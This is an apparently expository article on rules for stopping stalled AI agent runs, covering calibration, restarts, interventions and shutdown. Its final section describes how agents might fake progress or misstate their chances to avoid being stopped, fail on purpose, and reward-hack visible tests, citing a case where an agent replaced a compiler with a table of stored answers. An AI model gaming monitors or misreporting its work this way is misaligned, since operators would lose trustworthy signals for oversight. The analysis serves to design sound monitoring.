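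An agent operator can treat a threshold in the same way. For example, the operator might reset the threshold every month to the fifth-highest maximum failure score among the latest 100 successful runs. The operator can test this whole procedure by replaying a year of complete runs in order, updating the threshold each month and counting the false stops.

Under E20, the sponsor similarly has to specify, before the trial, the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change allowed and the rule expected to govern it. The plan should also list reasons that might justify departing from that rule. The FDA advises keeping the allowed changes few and simple in late-stage trials.

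It also treats some changes as safer than others. For example, investigators may need to enlarge a trial because patients' results vary more than expected. They can measure that variation without separating the treated patients from the others, so the change can't be a reaction to how well the drug is doing. Similarly, an agent operator could adjust when checks happen based only on how many steps runs take, without looking at which ones succeeded. If a new model typically takes 30% more steps, the first check would move from step 20 to step 26.

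E20 still appears to be a draft. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025. The FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), the Swiss regulator's report on the ICH's June 2026 meeting, lists only one final guideline, on the general conduct of trials. A short notice in GMP Publishing's *ICH* about the November 2026 meeting mentions the adoption of a guideline on drug stability but not E20. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that drug companies have objected to the draft because it seems to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one.

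The timing of checks can change too. Interim analyses rarely happen exactly on schedule, and the FDA accepts methods that allow for this, for example when a monitoring committee can meet only on certain dates. An error-spending function allows this flexibility by setting the total error allowed by any point in the trial, whether or not the planners scheduled an analysis there.

Suppose an agent has a cap of 200 steps, and the operator allows a false-stop rate of 5% and uses the earlier spending function with *c* = −2. Out of 1,000 good runs, the rule can stop a total of at most 5 by step 50, 13 by step 100 and 27 by step 150. If a slow test suite delays the second check to step 120, the total allowed by that check rises to 18. The second check can then stop up to 13 good runs instead of 8, and the third up to 9 instead of 14. The operator sets each threshold using the scores of past successful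 runs at the step where the check actually happens.

The planned error rate holds only if the timing of checks doesn't depend on the failure score. If someone adds checks whenever a run looks bad, the rule will catch more runs, including good ones, at their worst moments.

### Stopping without calibration runs

Lee and colleagues try to avoid calibration runs altogether. Their method, CES, divides a model's reasoning into chunks at blank lines and makes the model give an answer of at most 24 tokens after each chunk. The progress signal is the number of consecutive chunks with the same answer, capped at eight, divided by eight and then smoothed.

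CES keeps two running totals of evidence, both of which are e-processes if their assumptions hold. The first grows when the signal is above its long-term average, and CES accepts the current answer once this total is high enough. The second grows when the signal falls and can lead CES to abandon the attempt, so it is closer to a futility rule.

The evidence for abandoning starts at 1. After each chunk, CES multiplies it by 1 + λ if the signal fell and by 1 − λ if it rose, and leaves it unchanged if the signal stayed the same. The stake λ depends only on earlier chunks:

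λ = (falls − rises) / (1 + falls + rises), kept between 0 and 0.5

CES abandons the attempt when the evidence reaches 1/α. If the signal falls after every chunk, λ is 0 the first time and 0.5 from then on, so the evidence is 1 after the first fall and is multiplied by 1.5 at each later one. It passes the limit at the seventh fall if α = 0.1 (a limit of 10) and at the thirteenth if α = 0.01 (a limit of 100).

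If the signal does not tend to fall, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α, for any model and any task. But this guarantee covers only the signal, which does not always track progress. The signal falls when a model drops a wrong answer to look for a better one, and it rises when a model settles on a wrong answer.

The difference is large in practice. Lee and colleagues tested three models on four collections of mathematics problems. With α = 0.1, CES accepted a wrong answer in 36% of the attempts that would have succeeded if the model had continued. With α = 0.01, it did so in 19%. In these cases CES accepted an answer too early rather than abandoning the attempt, but the success is lost just as it is in a false stop.

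With α = 0.1, the rates also ranged from 19% to 61% across the 12 combinations of model and problem set. An operator can use the same α everywhere without calibration, but can't expect the same error rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a strict limit on wrong answers.

CES did use tokens more efficiently than Conformal Thinking. The table shows the share of problems solved within a given token budget. For Conformal Thinking, each entry uses the signal that performed best. Without early stopping, the models solved 72.6% of the problems.

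| Token budget, share of a full attempt | Conformal Thinking, may abandon | CES, may abandon | Conformal Thinking, may only accept early | CES, may only accept early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.8% | 51.7% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| 60% | 44.5% | 61.6% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 69.0% |

Most of the advantage disappears when neither method is allowed to abandon an attempt. Letting CES abandon attempts helped at the smallest budget in the table but lowered accuracy at the other two, so this part of the method, which resembles a futility rule, brought no consistent benefit.

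Asking for an answer after every chunk also increases token use by 45% to 85% if CES never stops an attempt. The budgets in the table include these extra tokens.

### From reasoning to agent runs

A chain of reasoning and an agent's run are both long sequences of dependent steps with one final result, and in both a stopping rule has many chances to make a mistake. But a reasoning model can produce a short answer at any time for a program to compare with the previous one, while a half-finished software repair has no such answer. Agents also receive new information from their tools, so one test result can suddenly change a run's chance of success.

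CES could use the number of tests passed as its signal instead. Its abandonment rule would then stop none of the five invented runs in the earlier table of test counts. This avoids the four false stops that a patience of three checks would cause, but it also fails to stop the run that never makes progress, because that run's counts go up about as often as they go down. A flat signal adds no evidence, so an agent could stay at zero passed tests for days without being stopped.

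CES also reacts slowly to late failures, because λ stays at zero until falls outnumber rises. If the signal rose at 20 checks, it must fall more than 20 times before the evidence starts to grow. Stronger agents tend to fail late, after a period of real progress, so this delay would affect many of their failures. Lee and colleagues also tested science questions and predicting the output of short programs, but not agents. For now, CES is better suited to deciding when a reasoning model has finished than when an agent has stalled.

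### The outcomes that a live rule hides

The monthly update suggested earlier has a flaw once the rule is live, because the only successful runs available for the next update are those that the current threshold allowed to finish. None of them has a maximum score above that threshold, so the next threshold will be lower and will stop about 5% of the good runs that the current one would have kept. If every update uses only runs that finished under the latest threshold, the share of all good runs stopped rises from 5% under the first threshold to about 10% under the second and about 40% under the tenth, while the operator's records suggest a false-stop rate of 5% every month.

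The remedy is to let a random share of runs continue after an alarm. When a run triggers its first alarm, the software has a chance of, say, 10% of ignoring that alarm and all later ones, in which case the run continues to its normal end or the cap. In the next update, each success among these runs counts as ten, because it also represents about nine stopped runs that would have succeeded.

Suppose a rule raises alarms in 200 of 1,000 runs. The software lets 20 of the 200 continue, and 3 of them succeed, so the best estimate is that 15% of the alarms, or about 30 of the 200, were false. Because only 20 runs continued, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 3% to 38%, or 6 to 76 false alarms.

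The operator can also estimate the false-stop rate from this. If 570 of the 800 runs without an alarm succeeded, about 600 of the 1,000 runs would have succeeded without the rule, and the rule would have stopped 30 of them, or 5%. The interval for the alarms gives a false-stop rate of about 1% to 12%.

With the earlier values of $40 for a success and $3 for finishing a run, stopping is worthwhile only if fewer than 7.5% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The estimate of 15% suggests that the threshold is too aggressive, but the interval includes rates on both sides of 7.5%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 200 continued runs, or 2,000 alarms if 10% of the runs that trigger one are still continued. The test here earns more than it costs, because finishing the 20 runs costs $60 and the three successes are worth $120.

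The software has to choose at random which runs to continue. If people choose, they will tend to pick promising runs, and the alarms will look less reliable than they are. The agent should also get no help or time that it would not have had without the alarm.

The share of runs allowed to continue after an alarm can vary if the software records the probability it used for each run. An operator might let half of the runs with borderline alarms continue but only one in twenty of those with the strongest alarms, and count each success as 2 or 20 successes, respectively. For a new agent, the operator could start with a share of 100%, so that the monitor records alarms without stopping anything, and reduce it after collecting enough successful runs. The operator should exclude runs that could do damage outside the test environment before the draw, and the estimate then applies only to the remaining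 runs.

### Testing a rule before use

Before a rule goes live, the operator can test it in five steps:

1. Collect complete runs, including the expensive failures. Runs that finished under an earlier stopping rule are a biased sample unless that rule let a random share of its alarms continue.
2. Divide the runs by task, so that all attempts at a task are either in the training data or in the test data. For software repairs, it is safer to keep whole projects together, because bugs in the same project share file names and code.
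3. Replay the rule on the test runs. At each check, the monitor may read only what was available at that point. The run ends at the first alarm that would have stopped it, and the savings are the cost of all later steps minus the cost of monitoring.
4. Replay a simple step limit on the same runs, set so that it stops as many good runs as the monitor does. If the monitor doesn't save clearly more, the step limit is the better choice because it is cheaper and easier to maintain.
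5. Freeze the monitor, the schedule and the threshold or the formula for updating it. Write down what counts as passing, then test the rule once on fresh runs.

FailFast shows why the fourth step matters, since step count alone achieved more than half of its savings.

For the final test, suppose the operator collects 200 successful runs on different tasks and wants 95% confidence that the false-stop rate is below 5%. The rule passes only if it would have stopped four or fewer of them. If it would have stopped six, the estimated rate is 3%, but the 95% interval reaches 6.4%, so the operator can't conclude with that confidence that the rate is below 5%.

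After a failed test, the operator may adjust the rule but needs new runs for the next test. A rule with an actual false-stop rate of exactly 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing this test by luck. If the operator tries five such rules, the chance that at least one passes is about one in eight.

The fresh runs should go through the live system, with the monitor recording its alarms but not acting on them. This can reveal problems that a replay misses. For example, if the monitor takes two minutes to give a score, the agent can take several more steps before the run ends, so the replay will have overstated the savings.

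### Who may override the rule

Futility rules in clinical trials are usually non-binding, and a stopping rule for agents can be too, which lets operators override it. Continuing a run after an alarm can only lower the false-stop rate, but wastes more compute. Stopping a run without an alarm can raise that rate, and tests of the rule don't measure how often such stops are wrong. This caution doesn't apply to stopping a run to prevent harm, which should always be possible.

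Someone who needs the result has a reason to want the run to continue. In clinical trials, an independent monitoring committee advises on whether to stop. That would be excessive for a $3 run, but for an expensive one, the person who requested the task could explain why it should continue, and a colleague responsible for the budget could decide.

The plan should list acceptable reasons for an override, limited to facts that the monitor could not have used. For example, an outage at an outside service may explain an hour of repeated errors, or a reviewer may have confirmed that an unusual approach is sound. The amount already spent is not an acceptable reason. An override should grant a fixed amount of extra time or money once, and the original cap should still apply unless the plan allows raising it.

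For every alarm, the operator should record:

- the task and the versions of the agent, its software and the monitor
- the failure score at each check, the threshold and the step at which the alarm came
- the cost so far and the estimated cost of finishing
- the result of the random draw and the probability used
- any override, with the person's name, the reason and the extra budget
- the final outcome, if the run continued

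The random draw must come before any override, or the most promising runs would be missing from the random sample. Keeping the two groups apart also lets the operator judge the people who override the rule. If 8 of 20 overridden runs succeed, compared with 3 of 20 randomly continued ones, the staff may be noticing something the monitor does not detect, although a difference of this size could still be chance. If the same rates hold for 100 runs in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the recorded reasons for the overrides can help the operator improve the monitor.

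## What to do with a run once the rule fires

An operator who gets an alarm can end the run, but can also pause it, warn the agent, start again or pass the task to a stronger model. These responses differ widely in what a false alarm costs. Suppose again that a success is worth $40 and finishing the run costs $3. The last column shows the average loss when the run would have succeeded, using invented figures for each response:

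| Response | Assumption | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | no second attempt | $37 |
| Pause it for a person | five minutes of review at $60 an hour, then the run resumes | $5 |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | the warning ruins one good run in five | $8 |
| Restart from nothing | a $6 attempt that succeeds half the time | $23 |
| Restart with some of the earlier work | a $6 attempt that succeeds nine times in ten | $7 |
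| Pass the task to a stronger model | a $15 attempt that succeeds nine times in ten | $16 |

If the run would have failed, ending it saves $3, while having a reviewer check it costs $5 and may only confirm the failure. Restarting or switching to a stronger model costs more than finishing the run, but can turn a failure into a success.

### Why restarting can help

The theory of restarts comes from search programs that make random choices. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) describes running such a program 10,000 times on a single puzzle, in which a grid must be completed so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. Half of the runs undid at most one guess, but 0.5% were still unfinished after undoing 100,000. Statisticians call a distribution of run lengths *heavy-tailed* when extremely long runs are this common.

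Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of finishing after 1 unit of work and otherwise takes 100 units. Without restarts, the expected work is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.3 units. If the operator abandons and restarts every attempt that is unfinished after 1 unit, it takes 1/0.3 attempts on average to get one that finishes, so the expected work falls to about 3.3 units.

According to *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007), restarting is worthwhile when finishing the current attempt is expected to take more resources than completing a new one. In the example, an attempt that is unfinished after 1 unit still needs 99 more, while a new attempt needs 70.3 on average, even without further restarts.

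Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, cut the time for a planning problem about trucks and aircraft from 108 minutes to an average of 95 seconds by adding random choices and restarts. The gain depended on the cutoff, which they measured in *backtracks*, the number of guesses the program had undone:

| Restart after this many backtracks | Average total backtracks to a solution |
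|---|---|
| 4 | 147,816 |
| 16 | 1,861 |
| 250 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 307,550 |

A cutoff of 4 ended nearly every attempt before it could succeed, and a cutoff of 128,000 let hopeless ones run too long. On another planning problem, where running times were not heavy-tailed, randomising the search reduced the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff every time. For an unknown distribution, they proposed attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, times a basic unit. The expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used data from real searches to simulate this schedule for a search in which a language model proposes control rules. The schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8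 times as many iterations as the best cutoff, which an operator couldn't have known in advance.

### When the slow runs are tasks the agent cannot do

This assumes that each new attempt at the same task has a fresh chance of being fast. Suppose an operator runs 100 different tasks once each, and 30 finish at a cost of 1 while 70 finish at a cost of 100. These records look the same as those in the example above. But if the 30 tasks are easy and always cost 1, and the 70 are hard and always cost 100, the hard tasks will never finish with a cutoff at 1. If the agent can't do the hard tasks at all, restarting them only adds to the total cost.

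To tell these cases apart, an operator has to run the same task several times, as Gomes and colleagues did with their puzzle. For coding agents, much of the variation in outcomes seems to lie between tasks. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts at software issues by four combinations of model and agent software in *Continue or Restart?*. They measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task, on a scale where 1 means that all attempts at a task end the same way, and found values from 0.71 to 0.82.

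The possibility that a task is impossible is enough to limit how many restarts are worthwhile. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible for the agent, and it has a 60% chance of solving each of the others per attempt. A first attempt then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible, so the chance falls to 17% for a second attempt and 8% for a third. If an attempt costs $6 and a success is worth $40, the break-even chance is 15%, so the operator should try a second time but not a third.

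### Restarting on a fixed budget

A restart also has to repeat the work the first attempt already did. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed their recorded attempts with a total budget of 75,000 tokens per task. At 20,000 tokens, a simple monitor scored each run, and the rule replaced the lower-scoring half with new attempts that had the remaining 55,000 tokens.

| Agent software and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
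|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

The researchers tried 224 restart policies with different budgets and thresholds, including some that chose runs at random. Letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than 216 of these policies and tied with seven. The remaining policy solved more tasks than continuing did, but by less than 0.01 percentage points and at a higher cost.

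The monitor could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, with an AUC of about 0.50. A version of the FailFast monitor trained without the intermediate test results did no better at 20,000 tokens. In one of the two Qwen3.5 settings, restarting the runs the monitor flagged still beat restarting random ones by 2 percentage points, because the monitor flagged fewer runs on easy tasks than random selection did. A comparison with random restarts can therefore make a monitor look useful even when the operator would do better not to restart at all.

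A cutoff that suits one model can also sharply lower another's success rate. Jain and Vedam gave agents 30 model calls for each of seven software bugs. Abandoning each unfinished attempt after 16 calls and using the remaining 14 for a new one raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points, a gain that came from a single failed run. The same rule cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points, because many of its successes came after call 16.

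Restarts look better when they use time that would otherwise go unused. In many of the long research and engineering runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the agent quit before its time was up. Starting a new attempt in the remaining time and keeping the best result added 4.4 points on one benchmark and 3.5 on the other. Taking time from a run that was still working to make a new attempt lowered scores by 5.8 and 5.1 points.

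### RestartSmart: keeping the edits and dropping the reasoning

A failed run may contain a nearly correct repair. RestartSmart, the second half of the system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, is designed to save it. When the FailFast monitor raises an alarm, the same model starts a new attempt with a full budget, no record of the earlier conversation, and the project restored to its original state. The agent also gets a small tool that can display the stopped run's code edits, apply them, or undo them.

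The new attempt starts with the stopped run's edits switched off. A note warns the agent that the edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and tells it to reproduce the bug before trying them. The researchers passed on only the code because they had found that long written summaries of the stopped run tended to make the new attempt repeat the same faulty reasoning.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when the monitor's target false-stop rate was 25%. The figures in brackets are the increase in tokens after subtracting the tokens that early stopping saved.

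| Model | No stopping | Restart from nothing | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded if left to continue. Restarting from nothing lost 22 of those 80 successes and rescued 23 of the 114 failures, for a net gain of one. RestartSmart lost 7 successes and rescued 33 failures, for a net gain of 26. Its advantage over restarting from nothing was statistically significant for this model. The advantage was not significant for either of the other two models alone, but it was when the researchers pooled all three.

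RestartSmart used enough additional tokens for about 219 ordinary runs. That is more than eight runs for each extra success, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary success. For Qwen3.6-27B, RestartSmart is worth using only if a success is worth more than about 5.6 times the compute an ordinary success takes on average.

Much of that overhead comes from waiting. An alarm often arrives just before an edit or in the middle of a series of edits. If the agent has renamed a function in one file but not yet in the files that use it, the saved code may be worse than the original. RestartSmart therefore waits for the old run's next edit, then ends the run once it has gone five steps without another. When the researchers ended runs at the alarm instead, 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs failed after the restart, compared with 8.8% with waiting. Part of the improvement may come from the extra time, which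 lets a good run get closer to a complete repair.

Jain and Vedam tried a different way of keeping earlier work, but it did not help. When an agent had made three invalid tool calls in a row, they deleted the conversation, kept all the agent's files and started a new conversation with an instruction to continue. With this reset, the agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts at four tasks, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost was 57% higher. The tasks were almost too hard for the agent even without the reset, and the new conversation had to start from the old files, whereas RestartSmart makes using them optional.

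### Warning the agent and letting it continue

A warning, unlike a restart, lets the agent keep everything it has done, but interrupting a run can still do harm. The interruptions that Vasudev and colleagues tested greatly lowered scores on question-answering tasks, even though their monitor had an AUC of 0.94. Undoing the agent's last action, for example, lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 26 points.

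The interruptions often made agents abandon correct answers. Qwen-3-8B immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interruptions it kept searching until it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to 46%. In every run that the interruptions ruined, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps.

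In one test, Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of questions correctly without interruptions, 51% with the monitor, and 49% when the software interrupted it just as often but at random. The researchers estimate that even a perfect monitor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have added only 4 to 8 points.

Whether an intervention helps depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without it, *r* the share of those failures that it rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

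*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the intervention helps only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before using an intervention. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, which gives the 82% threshold mentioned earlier. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The measured gain on all 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of *d* is rough because it uses only tasks the agent would complete without the intervention, and an agent that fails 89% of the time completes only five or six tasks out of 50.

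The study tested only corrections made during a run, but its formula applies to any response, including termination. Ending a run without a second attempt can save money, but it can't raise the success rate. It rescues no failures, so *r* is zero and the threshold is 100%. In the restart experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from nothing rescued 23 of the 167 failures and ruined 22 of the 333 successes, which gives a threshold of 32%. The gain was small because the model's failure rate, 33%, was just above that threshold. RestartSmart's threshold was only about 10%.

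Warnings may work better for weaker agents. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* also tested advice from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, during the run. With this advice, Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate rose 4.2 points and Qwen3.6-27B's fell 3.2 points, though neither change was statistically significant.

### Asking a person or a stronger model

Pausing a run is the safest response to a false alarm if someone answers quickly and the agent can resume where it left off. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents could escalate a problem instead of finishing the task. In one condition, a tool failed for only two calls and then worked again, but ten of 816 runs still escalated and delivered no repair.

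Paying a reviewer during a pause can also cost more than the rest of a cheap run, so it makes sense to reserve pauses for runs that are expensive or could do damage. After a long pause, the provider may no longer have the processed context stored. Rereading 200,000 tokens at the full price of $8 per million then costs $1.60, instead of 16 cents if the context were still stored.

Switching to a stronger model helps most on tasks that the first agent can't do, where restarts are least useful. A different agent can help too. On 7,102 tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues could compare, the same Qwen3.5 model solved 47% with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands. Those figures cover all the tasks, and the success rate is probably lower on tasks where one agent has already stalled. A false alarm wastes the price difference between the two models, and loses the result if the stronger model fails. An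 operator can measure both losses by passing a random sample of flagged runs to the stronger model while the original runs continue.

### Stopping without losing work or leaving damage

Before ending a run, the operator should save enough to resume it if the rule fired by mistake. A record of code changes may not be enough because, as *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out, an agent also installs packages, fills databases, changes settings and starts services. A snapshot of the whole machine preserves all of this. The operator should also save the conversation, which the snapshot may not include, and a separate copy of the best result so far. In the replays by Zheng and colleagues, using the last attempt's result instead of the best one lost about 8 points.

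Resuming can repeat more work than the operator expects. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes runs in which a script starts several agents. If the operator stops the whole run and relaunches it unchanged, completed agents keep their results. Stopping just one agent counts as a failure, and relaunching then reruns that agent and every agent that started after it, including those that had finished.

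A program can handle simple technical stalls without human help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes game-playing agents that sometimes froze during runs lasting many hours. After 30 minutes without activity, a supervisor program restarted the agent in a new conversation but kept its files and the game state. The agent then had to work out the situation from those files. The supervisor allowed at most ten such recoveries per game, so a persistent fault couldn't cause endless restarts.

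Changes to outside systems are harder because a snapshot can't undo them. Suppose an agent has to issue 200 refunds and the rule ends the run after 120. If the operator restores a snapshot from before the first refund, the agent will start again and pay 120 customers twice. The payment system's log shows which refunds went through, and the new attempt should use it to skip them. Giving each refund a unique number from the start also helps, because the payment system can then reject a repeated request.

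To shut down a run, the software should first block new actions and let any action in progress finish, or check whether it took effect, since a request can succeed even if the reply never arrives. It can then reverse incomplete changes or mark them for a person to review. Next, it should end background programs, shut down rented machines that would keep adding to the bill, and withdraw the agent's access. If an action is causing harm, the software should cut off access at once and handle incomplete changes afterwards.

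The person who takes over needs a short account of the work as well as the log of the alarm. It should contain:

- the original request, any deadline and the reason for the alarm
- the location of the saved state and the best result so far, with its test results
- the approaches the agent tried and how each one failed
- every change outside the test environment, marked as complete, reversed or uncertain
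- the decision the person has to make, such as whether to resume, restart or drop the task

A program should take the test results and the list of outside changes directly from the logs. The agent can help explain what it was trying to do, but an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will write a misleading handover.

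## Whether agents could learn to fake progress to avoid being stopped

Agents give misleading accounts of their work even when nobody is about to stop them. A stopping rule gives them another possible reason to do so, because it lets runs that look productive continue. If agents adapt to the rule, the operator's measurements of its false-stop rate and failure capture become unreliable, because they came from agents that had not adapted.

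### Three ways a progress signal can lose its meaning

The simplest way for an agent to fake progress is to work on passing the tests it can see when those tests cover only part of the task. The count of passed tests rises while the work gets no closer to passing the verifier. This doesn't involve the monitor and requires only a visible target that is easier to reach than the real goal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to operate a company's business software. The software returned an error for a wrong field name, but not for a poor choice or a breach of company policy. In one case, an agent decided without any evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not their solutions were right.

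Training can also favour habits that keep runs going, even if the agent has no information about the monitor. This can happen only if the stopping rule is active while the developer collects training runs, and stopped runs count for less than finished ones. Suppose half of an agent's successful runs are quiet, with long stretches of reading between edits, and half are busy, with many small edits. The rule wrongly stops 30% of the quiet runs and 5% of the busy ones. If the developer trains the next version on the remaining successes, 58% of the examples are busy. If each version copies the mix in its training data, that share reaches 82% after five rounds, even though busy runs were never more likely to succeed. Failing runs would probably become busier too, so the monitor would catch fewer of them.

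Finally, an agent might deliberately act to avoid being stopped. It would need information about what the stopping rule measures, a way to change that measurement, and a reason to keep running. An agent trained to complete tasks already has that reason, because it can't finish a task if it is stopped first.

### What different rewards encourage

Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failing or being stopped, and no reward for saving compute. If a run has a chance *p* of success, the agent earns *p* on average by continuing and 0 by quitting. Quitting therefore never increases its expected reward, even when *p* is 0.1%.

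An agent can increase its expected reward by looking busy. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of success if it continues, and the monitor has a 60% chance of stopping it. The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If a few showy but useless edits cut the chance of being stopped to 20%, the expected reward doubles to 0.08. Even if the wasted steps lower the chance of success from 10% to 8%, the expected reward is 0.064, which is still higher than 0.04.

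Faking progress doesn't help in a hopeless run, because avoiding a stop is useful only if the run later succeeds. The incentive to fake comes from runs that still have some chance of success, including those the rule would stop by mistake. But if training reinforces the habit in those runs, it may carry over to hopeless ones.

One remedy is to give the agent a reward *h* for honestly reporting that it cannot finish. The agent then does best to quit when its chance of success falls below *h*. In the earlier example, where a success is worth $40 and finishing costs $3, an *h* of 0.075 matches the chance of success at which the operator breaks even. An *h* of 0.3 would make the agent abandon a task with a 25% chance of success, even though spending the $3 would earn $10 on average. The agent also has to recognise when it can no longer finish. Training on examples improved this skill in *BAGEN*.

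A fixed *h* also does not account for how much work is left. When finishing costs only $1 more, continuing is worthwhile for the operator if the chance of success is above 2.5%, but an agent with an *h* of 0.075 would still quit at 5%.

Subtracting a small amount from the agent's reward for each step solves this problem. If a step costs 5 cents and a success is worth $40, the operator subtracts 0.05/40, or 0.00125, per step. Finishing then reduces the reward by 0.075 when 60 steps remain and by 0.025 when 20 remain.

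| Reward | The agent does best to quit when its chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | never quits |
| 1 for success, 0.075 for admitting defeat | 7.5%, whatever the remaining cost |
| 1 for success, 0.3 for admitting defeat | 30%, whatever the remaining cost |
| 1 for success, minus the cost of each step | 7.5% with $3 left, 2.5% with $1 left |

The charge also removes the incentive to prolong a bad run. With a 5% chance of success and $3 left to spend, continuing loses 0.025 on average, so the agent gains nothing by looking busy. However, the operator has to put a value on success, and too high a charge could discourage useful work, such as running tests or reading code before editing it. The charge should reflect actual costs, because a flat price per step encourages the agent to do more in each step.

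All of these schemes depend on a reliable verifier. If the verifier accepts 10% of bad work, submitting something has an expected reward of at least 0.1, so an agent offered 0.075 for admitting defeat would never take it. To restore the 7.5% cut-off, the operator would have to raise *h* to 0.075 + 0.925 × 0.1, or about 0.17.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

An operator can also ask the agent for its chance of success and penalise inaccurate forecasts. With a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true estimate. One example is a penalty of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a run with a 10% chance of success, a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

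Penalizing forecast errors works less well when the forecast decides whether the run continues. Suppose the operator stops any run with a forecast below 15%, but lets a random sample of those runs finish to score their forecasts. An agent with a 10% chance of success can report 15% instead. This adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its expected penalty, but it preserves a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1. The operator would have to multiply the penalty by more than 40 to make the exaggeration unprofitable.

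A penalty that large creates a worse incentive, because the agent can influence the outcome. It can forecast certain failure, then fail on purpose to avoid the penalty. If the weight on the penalty is 40, failing on purpose earns a higher expected reward than honest work unless the chance of success is above 97.5%.

The operator can remove the incentive to fake progress in two ways. The first is to subtract reward for each step and stop a run only when its chance of success is below the break-even point. An agent below that point has no reason to exaggerate its chances, because continuing would lower its expected reward. The second is to get the forecast from a separate monitor that gains nothing when the run continues and can't make the run fail.

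### Passing visible tests without doing the work

The strongest evidence is for agents that pass a visible test without meeting the real goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks. They ranged in size from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

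For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. On a database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test combined all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference solution passed both sets of tests.

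Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks. With Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, although program size explained only part of the variation.

On one task, the agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

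A futility rule that relied on those tests would also have counted the 44-point gain as excellent progress and let the run continue while the hidden score fell from 43% to zero.

Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that didn't work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues count such cases as reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure, but they say this agent was not cheating deliberately. A monitor that counts visible tests overestimates progress whether or not the cheating is deliberate.

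More time did not reliably shrink the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so models released since these tests may do better. But none of these agents had a stopping rule, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved under one.

### How agents respond to information about what counts

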